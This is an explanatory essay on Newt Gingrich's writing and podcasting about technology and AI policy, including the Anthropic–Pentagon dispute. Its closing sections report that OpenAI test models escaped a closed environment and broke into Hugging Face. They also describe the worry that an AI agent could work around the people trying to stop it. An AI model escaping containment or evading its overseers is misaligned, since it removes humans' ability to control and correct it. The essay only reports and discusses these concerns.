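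In its final report, released in January 2001, the commission concluded that the weakness of American research and education was a greater threat to the country than any conventional war it could imagine. It recommended doubling federal spending on research and development by 2010.

Gingrich had helped close the Office of Technology Assessment because he saw it as a middleman, but he was happy for the government to pay for the science itself.

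He held fellowships at two conservative-leaning think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute in Washington and the Hoover Institution at Stanford. In an essay from these years, *The Age of Transitions*, he argued that a second technological revolution, based on biology and nanotechnology, was starting before the computer revolution had ended. He expected change to come faster than most institutions could handle where the two overlapped, and he wanted government to fund more science and rebuild its slow bureaucracies. His argument drew a good deal on the Tofflers' ideas.

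Gingrich taught military officers for more than two decades. By 2010 he was the longest-serving teacher on a course at the Air Force's Air University that prepares generals and admirals to command forces from several services together. He also taught at the National Defense University and informally advised Donald Rumsfeld, Bush's first defense secretary, who wanted smaller, faster forces that relied on precision weapons and computer networks.

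### The 2012 campaign and the Moon base

Gingrich announced his run for president in May 2011. Most of his senior aides resigned within a month, but strong debate performances took him to the top of the national polls by early December. His rivals then ran many television advertisements attacking him. He came fourth in Iowa and fifth in New Hampshire before winning South Carolina on January 21, 2012, with about 40 percent of the vote.

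Four days later, in Florida, he promised that the United States would have a permanent base on the Moon by the end of his second term, around 2020. The lunar base in *Window of Opportunity* had depended on a much larger NASA budget. This time he wanted to set aside a tenth of the agency's budget for prizes, so that private companies would compete to develop rockets and bear much of the cost. He believed a contest would produce cheaper spaceflight sooner than a government programme would.

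Mitt Romney, Gingrich's main rival, said in a debate that he would fire any executive who brought him a plan like Gingrich's Moon base. Gingrich lost the Florida primary by 47 to 32 percent. The Moon base proposal probably did not help, but Romney had also spent far more on advertising and beaten him in the debates, which were usually Gingrich's strength.

There was no moon base by 2020. Gingrich was more nearly right about private companies, which later made launches much cheaper, though mainly with the help of NASA contracts rather than prizes.

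Gingrich won only one more state, Georgia, and withdrew in May 2012, more than $4 million in debt. Four years later, his campaign still owed $4.6 million to 114 businesses and consultants. It asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC) for permission to close without paying them, but the FEC refused.

The campaign had also overlapped with the family business. Gingrich handed Gingrich Productions over to his wife, but he kept promoting its films and often held screenings alongside conservative events, according to The Fiscal Times' *Gingrich on Book Tour or Campaign Trail?* (2011). A watchdog group, Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, complained to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) that the company had illegally subsidised the campaign. The commissioners split 3–3 on whether there was reason to believe this and then closed the case, according to the FEC's *MUR #6518*.

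### "Breakout", Trump and China

In November 2013 Gingrich published *Breakout*, whose subtitle sets "pioneers of the future" against "prison guards of the past". His pioneers were inventors working on technologies such as online education, regenerative medicine and self-driving cars, which he thought could make life far better and cheaper within a generation. His prison guards were the regulators, established companies and politicians of both parties who stood in their way. He wanted government to remove obstacles, for example by approving new treatments faster, whereas with health records he had asked it to push a reluctant industry into using new technology.

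Donald Trump's rise revived Gingrich's career. Gingrich backed Trump earlier than most senior Republicans, made the final shortlist for running mate in 2016 and then said he did not want a cabinet post. In 2017, BuzzFeed News' *Newt Gingrich Is Living His Best Life* described him flying around the country to give speeches and sell books, with his understanding of Trump as his main selling point.

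His paid work continued to raise questions about disclosure. The Intercept (2017) pointed out that he was a senior adviser to Dentons, a law and lobbying firm, when he wrote an article urging Republicans to keep funding subsidies that health insurers wanted. His article identified him only as a former Speaker.

By 2019 he was again asking the government to do more. In *Trump vs. China*, written with Claire Christensen, he called the Chinese Communist Party the greatest threat facing the United States and described technology as a large part of the contest. He warned that if the Chinese company Huawei built the world's 5G networks, the fast mobile systems then coming into use, Beijing would gain wealth and the means to spy. He wanted Washington to stop the theft of American inventions, help build a 5G network free of Chinese equipment and compete harder in space. In *Breakout* he had mostly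 argued for less government interference, but competition with China gave him a reason to want national plans.

After the 2020 election, Gingrich supported Trump's false claims that Democrats had stolen it. He urged Trump to stop the counting of votes, called for the arrest of poll workers in Pennsylvania and refused to acknowledge Joe Biden's victory. Before leaving office, Trump put Gingrich on the Defense Policy Board, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon, in a reshuffle that replaced earlier members with loyalists. Biden's defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, dismissed all of Trump's appointees to the board in February 2021.

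### Gingrich 360 and Newt's World

The company and the podcast that now carry most of Gingrich's commentary both date from February 2019. In *Visionary Leader Newt Gingrich Launches New Original Podcast* (2019), the radio network Westwood One announced *Newt's World* as a free weekly show starting on February 17. Gingrich launched Gingrich 360 eight days later, The Washington Times (2019) reported, though Westwood One had already identified him as the company's chairman. The new company offered consulting, political advice and media production, which his earlier companies had handled separately.

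Westwood One promised that the podcast would not be about politics, but the second episode dealt with an alleged cover-up in Congress. The first was about George Washington and the third about gene therapy for blindness, and one on 5G was planned. In most episodes Gingrich interviews a guest, often the author of a new book.

In August 2020 the podcast moved to iHeartMedia, the largest American podcast publisher, under a four-year deal in which the two companies would also produce new shows with younger conservative hosts. By then it came out three times a week and had passed six million listens, according to iHeartMedia (2020). It had reached episode 948 by February 2026, and some recent episodes have covered AI. Podnews' *Newt's World* lists Gingrich 360 as the maker and iHeartMedia as the copyright holder.

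Gingrich founded Gingrich 360 and is still its chairman, but the company does not publicly name its owners. Callista Gingrich is a former chief executive. Gingrich 360's *About Us* lists Joe DeSantis, communications director of the 2012 campaign, as interim president.

The company publishes columns, newsletters and the podcast on Substack, a website that lets writers charge for subscriptions. The podcast is free on the usual apps, although Gingrich 360 sometimes puts its own posts of episodes behind a paywall, as the Gingrich 360 Team (2026) did in June. Some columns are open to everyone. Paying members of "Newt's Inner Circle" also get extra reports, a weekly digest and live question sessions with Gingrich. The company was already publishing members-only posts in 2020.

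Gingrich 360 also offers publishers Gingrich's weekly column for $7,000, according to its *Business Inquires*, and companies can hire the firm to help them "define and advance their policy goals without lobbying".

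## Artificial intelligence in the columns and the podcast, 2023–2026

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and in 2023 Gingrich began a series of podcast episodes on AI. In the first, Gingrich 360's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, he interviewed Will Rinehart of the Center for Growth and Opportunity, a free-market research centre at Utah State University. They started with examples listeners might already know, such as students who had ChatGPT write their papers, software that copied human voices, and the new AI version of Microsoft's search engine, Bing.

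In May 2023, in the Newt's World episode *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, Gingrich asked Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, whether Congress should regulate AI at all. Obernolte has a master's degree in AI, which is very rare in Congress. He was already working on legislation and had introduced a bill on AI and national security with Jimmy Panetta, a Democrat. Later that year, in Gingrich 360's *Rules for Robots*, Gingrich discussed the dangers of AI with James Broughel of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a libertarian think tank, and asked what regulations, "if any", the country needed. Broughel had just written a report on how to govern AI.

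In these episodes Gingrich was mainly the interviewer. He set out his own views in 2024, first in a short April video in which he described AI changing banking, education and the military, and then in two columns in May.

### The two columns of May 2024

The Washington Times (2024) published the first column on May 12. In it, Gingrich announced "two revolutions" that would overwhelm almost everything then in the news. One was AI, which he defined as computing power for understanding and managing "specific activities". His examples were controlling air traffic, defending an aircraft carrier group, reading medical scans, and Iron Dome, the Israeli system that calculates in real time which incoming rockets are likely to hit populated areas.

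The other was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would keep learning and improving without being limited to one subject. Gingrich called it theoretical and noted that some people think it is unattainable. He wrote that it could in principle outthink humans "and even compete with them". He believed it was still years away and suggested waiting until it was built to consider how to apply it.

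ChatGPT does not fit well into either category. It was not AGI, but it could already draft a letter, explain a disease and write computer code, whereas Iron Dome does one job. Gingrich took nearly all his examples from systems that do one job, so he had little to say about the kind of AI that had prompted his podcast series the year before. Waiting also makes more sense for the uses of AGI than for its risks. People who worry that such a system could escape human control argue that the precautions have to exist before the system does. Gingrich did not discuss that argument, although he had just written that AGI might compete with humans.

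Gingrich compared the change he expected from AI with the combined effect of electricity, chemistry and the internal combustion engine from about 1880. He argued that nobody then could have forecast what was coming. His favourite example was the horse manure that threatened to fill the vacant lots of London and New York in the 1890s, until cars solved that problem and created new ones. He concluded that people should imagine the future as boldly as the novelists Jules Verne and H.G. Wells did. But if nobody in 1880 could foresee the results, a bold plan drawn up in 2024 will probably be wrong too, as were the space forecasts to which he had attached dates. That seems a reason to try new things on a small scale first, which he did not propose.

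Gingrich then turned to Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who made the phrase "paradigm shift" famous. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that scientists normally solve puzzles within a shared framework. When too many puzzles go unsolved, a rival framework may replace the old one, and scientists trained in the old one often struggle to judge the new one fairly. Gingrich applied the idea to institutions. He expected that people's first instinct would be to use AI "to marginally improve existing bureaucracies", because they would see it through their existing habits. He thought the real gains would come from redesigning the work around what AI can do.

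Kuhn was writing about scientific theories, so the comparison is loose, but the claim about habits is plausible. Gingrich supported it mainly with complaints about two health agencies. He called the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention obsolete and claimed that AI, properly used, could have "dramatically improved" the response to COVID-19, without explaining how. He also said that Jonas Salk could never have tested his polio vaccine on more than a million children under the current rules of the Food and Drug Administration, which "prefer the certainty of disease over risks from cures". Delaying the vaccine would have cost lives, but Gingrich did not mention that in 1955 one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, sold batches containing live virus, which paralysed about 200 people and killed ten, or that the federal government supervised vaccines more strictly afterwards.

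In the second column, which Gingrich 360 also published, he wrote that he had set out to discuss how government should adopt AI but then decided this was "exactly wrong". He argued that bureaucracies force new technology into their existing culture, so the useful question is "how government can be adapted to AI".

His main evidence was a story from Dave Johnson's book *Fast Tanks and Heavy Bombers*. In March 1942 the head of the US Army's cavalry told General George Marshall that he wanted trucks to carry the horses to the edge of the battlefield, so they would be fresh when they charged German tanks. Marshall thanked him, then ordered him to retire at the end of the day and abolished his post.

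The story supports Gingrich's argument less than it appears to. Marshall was a career officer who ran an enormous bureaucracy, and he could change it in an afternoon because he had the authority. A president can dismiss the head of a federal agency but usually needs Congress to abolish the agency, as Gingrich, a former Speaker, knew well.

### Drucker's question at the motor vehicles office

Gingrich used a test from the management writer Peter Drucker to decide what government should keep. The test asks whether we would start doing something if we were not already doing it, and if the answer is no, we should stop. He named the Pentagon, the intelligence services, the State Department, international bureaucracies and "your local department of motor vehicles" as places to apply it. He predicted that applying the test would produce much smaller, cheaper and more effective systems, but he did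 not work through any of these examples.

The motor vehicles office is the easiest place to apply Drucker's question. A typical one tests new drivers, issues and renews licences, and registers cars. A state starting from nothing would still want somebody to check that new drivers can drive, and would still need a record of who owns which car. It would probably not build a hall where people queue to renew a licence, since software can check a photograph and take a payment. AI could also read applicants' documents and answer their questions at night. The state would therefore keep the examiner and the register but drop the queue and much of the clerks' routine work, so Gingrich's prediction of a smaller and cheaper office looks right in this case.

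Much of the saving has little to do with AI, though. Many states had already moved licence renewals online before ChatGPT existed, and Drucker's question would have pointed to the same change. Gingrich also left out what happens when the new system makes a mistake. Suppose software wrongly matches two drivers as the same person and cancels one licence. The driver may be unable to get to work and needs an official who can quickly restore it. A designer trying to cut staff could easily remove that official, because most of the time the official would have nothing to do.

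Drucker's question is much less useful for the Pentagon, because almost everyone would start an army today. People disagree about what kind of army and how large, and elected politicians still have to debate and settle that themselves, with or without AI.

In his other, more concrete examples, Gingrich imagined cheap diagnostic tools that people could use on themselves, and teaching software that would work out what a student already knows and plan backwards from the job the student wants. He predicted that medical interests would try to block the diagnostic tools and that the teachers' union would fight the teaching software "tooth and nail". They may well do so, but opponents could also have better reasons than protecting their income, such as a diagnostic tool that misses cancers. Gingrich did not say how the public could tell a self-interested objection from a sound one.

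An episode of Newt's World in early 2026 included a modest working example of what Gingrich had in mind. John Hart runs Open the Books, a non-profit that collects public spending records. He described a project that uses AI to let taxpayers compare what politicians say with what governments spend, and to look for patterns that suggest fraud. The project gives citizens a new way to check the bureaucracy without having to redesign it first.

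### From bureaucracy to the race with China

After Trump returned to office in January 2025, the podcast's AI episodes dealt more with national strategy. The first covered an AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance promised to keep American technology in the lead. Neil Chilson, a lawyer and computer scientist, told Gingrich on Newt's World that the summit had moved away from safety and towards competitiveness and wider access to AI. Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation. He welcomed the shift and wanted the United States to stay friendly to innovation.

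In April 2025 Gingrich interviewed the journalist Gary Rivlin on Newt's World about his book *AI Valley*. Rivlin argued that advanced models cost so much to develop that few start-ups can compete, which could entrench companies like Google and Microsoft. He was hopeful about AI in health care but wanted government regulation. According to Gingrich 360, Chilson returned that summer to discuss the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's July 2025 programme to speed up AI development, build infrastructure and promote American AI abroad.

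The podcast continued to cover domestic subjects. In *Will AI Take My Job* (2026), an episode of Newt's World, the economist Liya Palagashvili suggested that AI would change how people work more than it would replace them, and that more people might become self-employed. She pointed out that earlier technologies had destroyed some jobs and created more.

In April 2026 Gingrich talked to Wynton Hall of Breitbart News, a right-wing website, about a book on the race to control AI. According to the notes for the *Newt's World* episode, "The Race to Control AI", Hall called AI a defining challenge for national security and stressed the race against China. The episode also covered the need for more government spending on AI, the ethics of autonomous weapons, and the chance that cheap AI would strengthen smaller countries and armed groups.

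Gingrich sounded more uneasy that spring. He opened a March column for Gingrich 360, *New Age of Anxiety Emerges*, with a dancing robot that had run amok in a California restaurant, an accident at LaGuardia Airport and the war with Iran. A line under the title describes a gulf between the familiar world and one "we do not yet understand". It recalls Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock*, which Gingrich had admired for more than fifty years.

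### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Gingrich's most detailed discussions of AI in 2026 were about Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its Claude Gov was the first AI model used on the military's classified systems. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use the model for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Brookings' *Does the Anthropic-Pentagon feud mean the end of responsible AI* reports that on February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until the end of the week to allow unrestricted use. The two sides did not agree, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the company sued.

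In *AI and the U.S. Military*, the March 15, 2026 episode of Newt's World, Gingrich discussed the dispute with Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania. Horowitz thought the American military had been slow to adopt AI because it was already stronger than its rivals and saw little need to change. He compared AI with electricity and expected it to spread through logistics, intelligence and autonomous weapons.

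Gingrich returned to the subject with Chilson on June 4, in *AI Update* (Newt's World, 2026). His questions suggest sympathy for the Pentagon. He asked whether companies in other industries claim a right to approve how the government uses their products, and whether authority over military decisions should "ever reside with technology companies". However, in the edited transcript that Newt's World published, he never directly says who was right.

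Chilson answered that any company may refuse to sell to the government, but that AI is usually a continuing service, so a supplier might interrupt it during an operation. He argued that decisions about force belong to elected leaders and military officers, who are accountable to the public in a way companies are not. He expected the Pentagon to get the terms it wanted because several companies were competing for its business.

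This is a good argument against letting a supplier switch off a weapon during a battle. It is weaker against a supplier that states its conditions before signing, since the Pentagon can then buy from somebody else, as Chilson's own point about competition implies. On August 27 a federal court set aside the "supply chain risk" label. The pro-Trump America First Policy Institute objected in *Safeguarding the Homeland* that the court had given too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

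### Export controls, deployment and the Pope

In the same interview, Gingrich asked Chilson why he thought tighter export controls, which limit sales abroad of goods such as advanced AI chips, could strengthen China. Chilson replied that controls may slow China for a while but also give it a reason to build its own supply chain and later sell the results around the world. That is a real drawback, but China would probably have tried to build the supply chain anyway, because Beijing had made home-grown chips a national goal years before Washington restricted sales of AI chips. Whether the controls help depends on whether the years of delay outweigh the extra push, and Chilson estimated neither. Gingrich, who in *Trump vs. China* had wanted Washington to guard American technology more closely, did not press him in the published transcript.

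Chilson also said that American companies concentrate on frontier models, the most capable at any given time, while China builds "good enough" models and uses them across its economy. He expected the United States to keep its lead in the best models but feared that China might gain more from using AI, even with weaker models.

*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (Chan, 2026) supports part of this. Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. But he also described a "full-stack" effort that runs from chips and computing infrastructure to models and applications, so China's interest in AI extends beyond deployment.

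Gingrich made only two clear assertions of his own in the transcript. He said America can remain the world's leader if it recovers its "spirit of building and innovation". He also said he had noticed "relatively little discussion about government misuse of AI" in Pope Leo's recent 42,000-word encyclical, or formal letter, on AI. Chilson agreed and said surveillance and social control, especially in China, were among his biggest worries.

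The two men had begun the interview by discussing Anthropic, which was in court partly because it wanted a promise that its model would not be used for surveillance. In the transcript, neither connects the case to government misuse of AI. Someone who fears such misuse might see Anthropic's conditions as one possible safeguard, even if a law would be better.

### The choice of guests

Chilson has discussed AI on the podcast at least four times since April 2024, when Gingrich 360 listed him as the guest for an episode on AI policy. He once worked at the Center for Growth and Opportunity, the employer of Gingrich's first AI guest, Rinehart. Broughel's think tank and Palagashvili's employer, the Mercatus Center, also favour free markets. Rivlin, who feared the power of large companies, is the clearest exception.

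None of these guests is known mainly for fearing that people could lose control of advanced AI. The podcast has close to a thousand episodes, so the subject may have come up in passing, but Gingrich does not appear to have given an episode to anyone who holds that view.

He came close to the subject in June, when he asked Chilson whether we are entering a world "we fundamentally don't understand". Chilson said that in some ways we are, because AI systems behave less like ordinary software than like complex living things and can be hard to predict. He was reassured that people have long coped with complex systems in biology and the economy. Gingrich's listeners did not hear what a guest who feared loss of control would probably have answered, which is that an economy has no aims of its own, whereas an AI agent can pursue a goal and work around the people who try to stop it.

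### The record since August 2026

OpenAI revealed an example of such behaviour that summer. According to AFP's *US House Speaker warns curbing AI too sharply could leave China ahead* (2026), models it was testing had escaped from a closed environment, gone online and broken into Hugging Face, where developers store and share code. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called on the industry to slow down.

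Leading Republicans were unconvinced. The current Speaker of the House warned that strict limits on AI could let China take the lead, AFP reported. Trump told journalists at his Irish golf resort that whoever wins with AI wins, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). He also said that all the country needs is a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*.

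Gingrich is not known to have commented publicly on the break-in or the call for a slowdown. His last known piece on AI, *America Risks Falling Behind Communist China in the AI Development Race* (Gingrich, 2026), appeared in the New York Sun on August 2 and returned to the contest with Beijing. Editors usually write a newspaper's headlines, so the title indicates the subject but is poor evidence of what he wanted done. He may well agree with Trump about the slowdown, given their alliance and his long-standing worry about China, but he does not seem to have said so. No published rebuttal of his AI columns is known.
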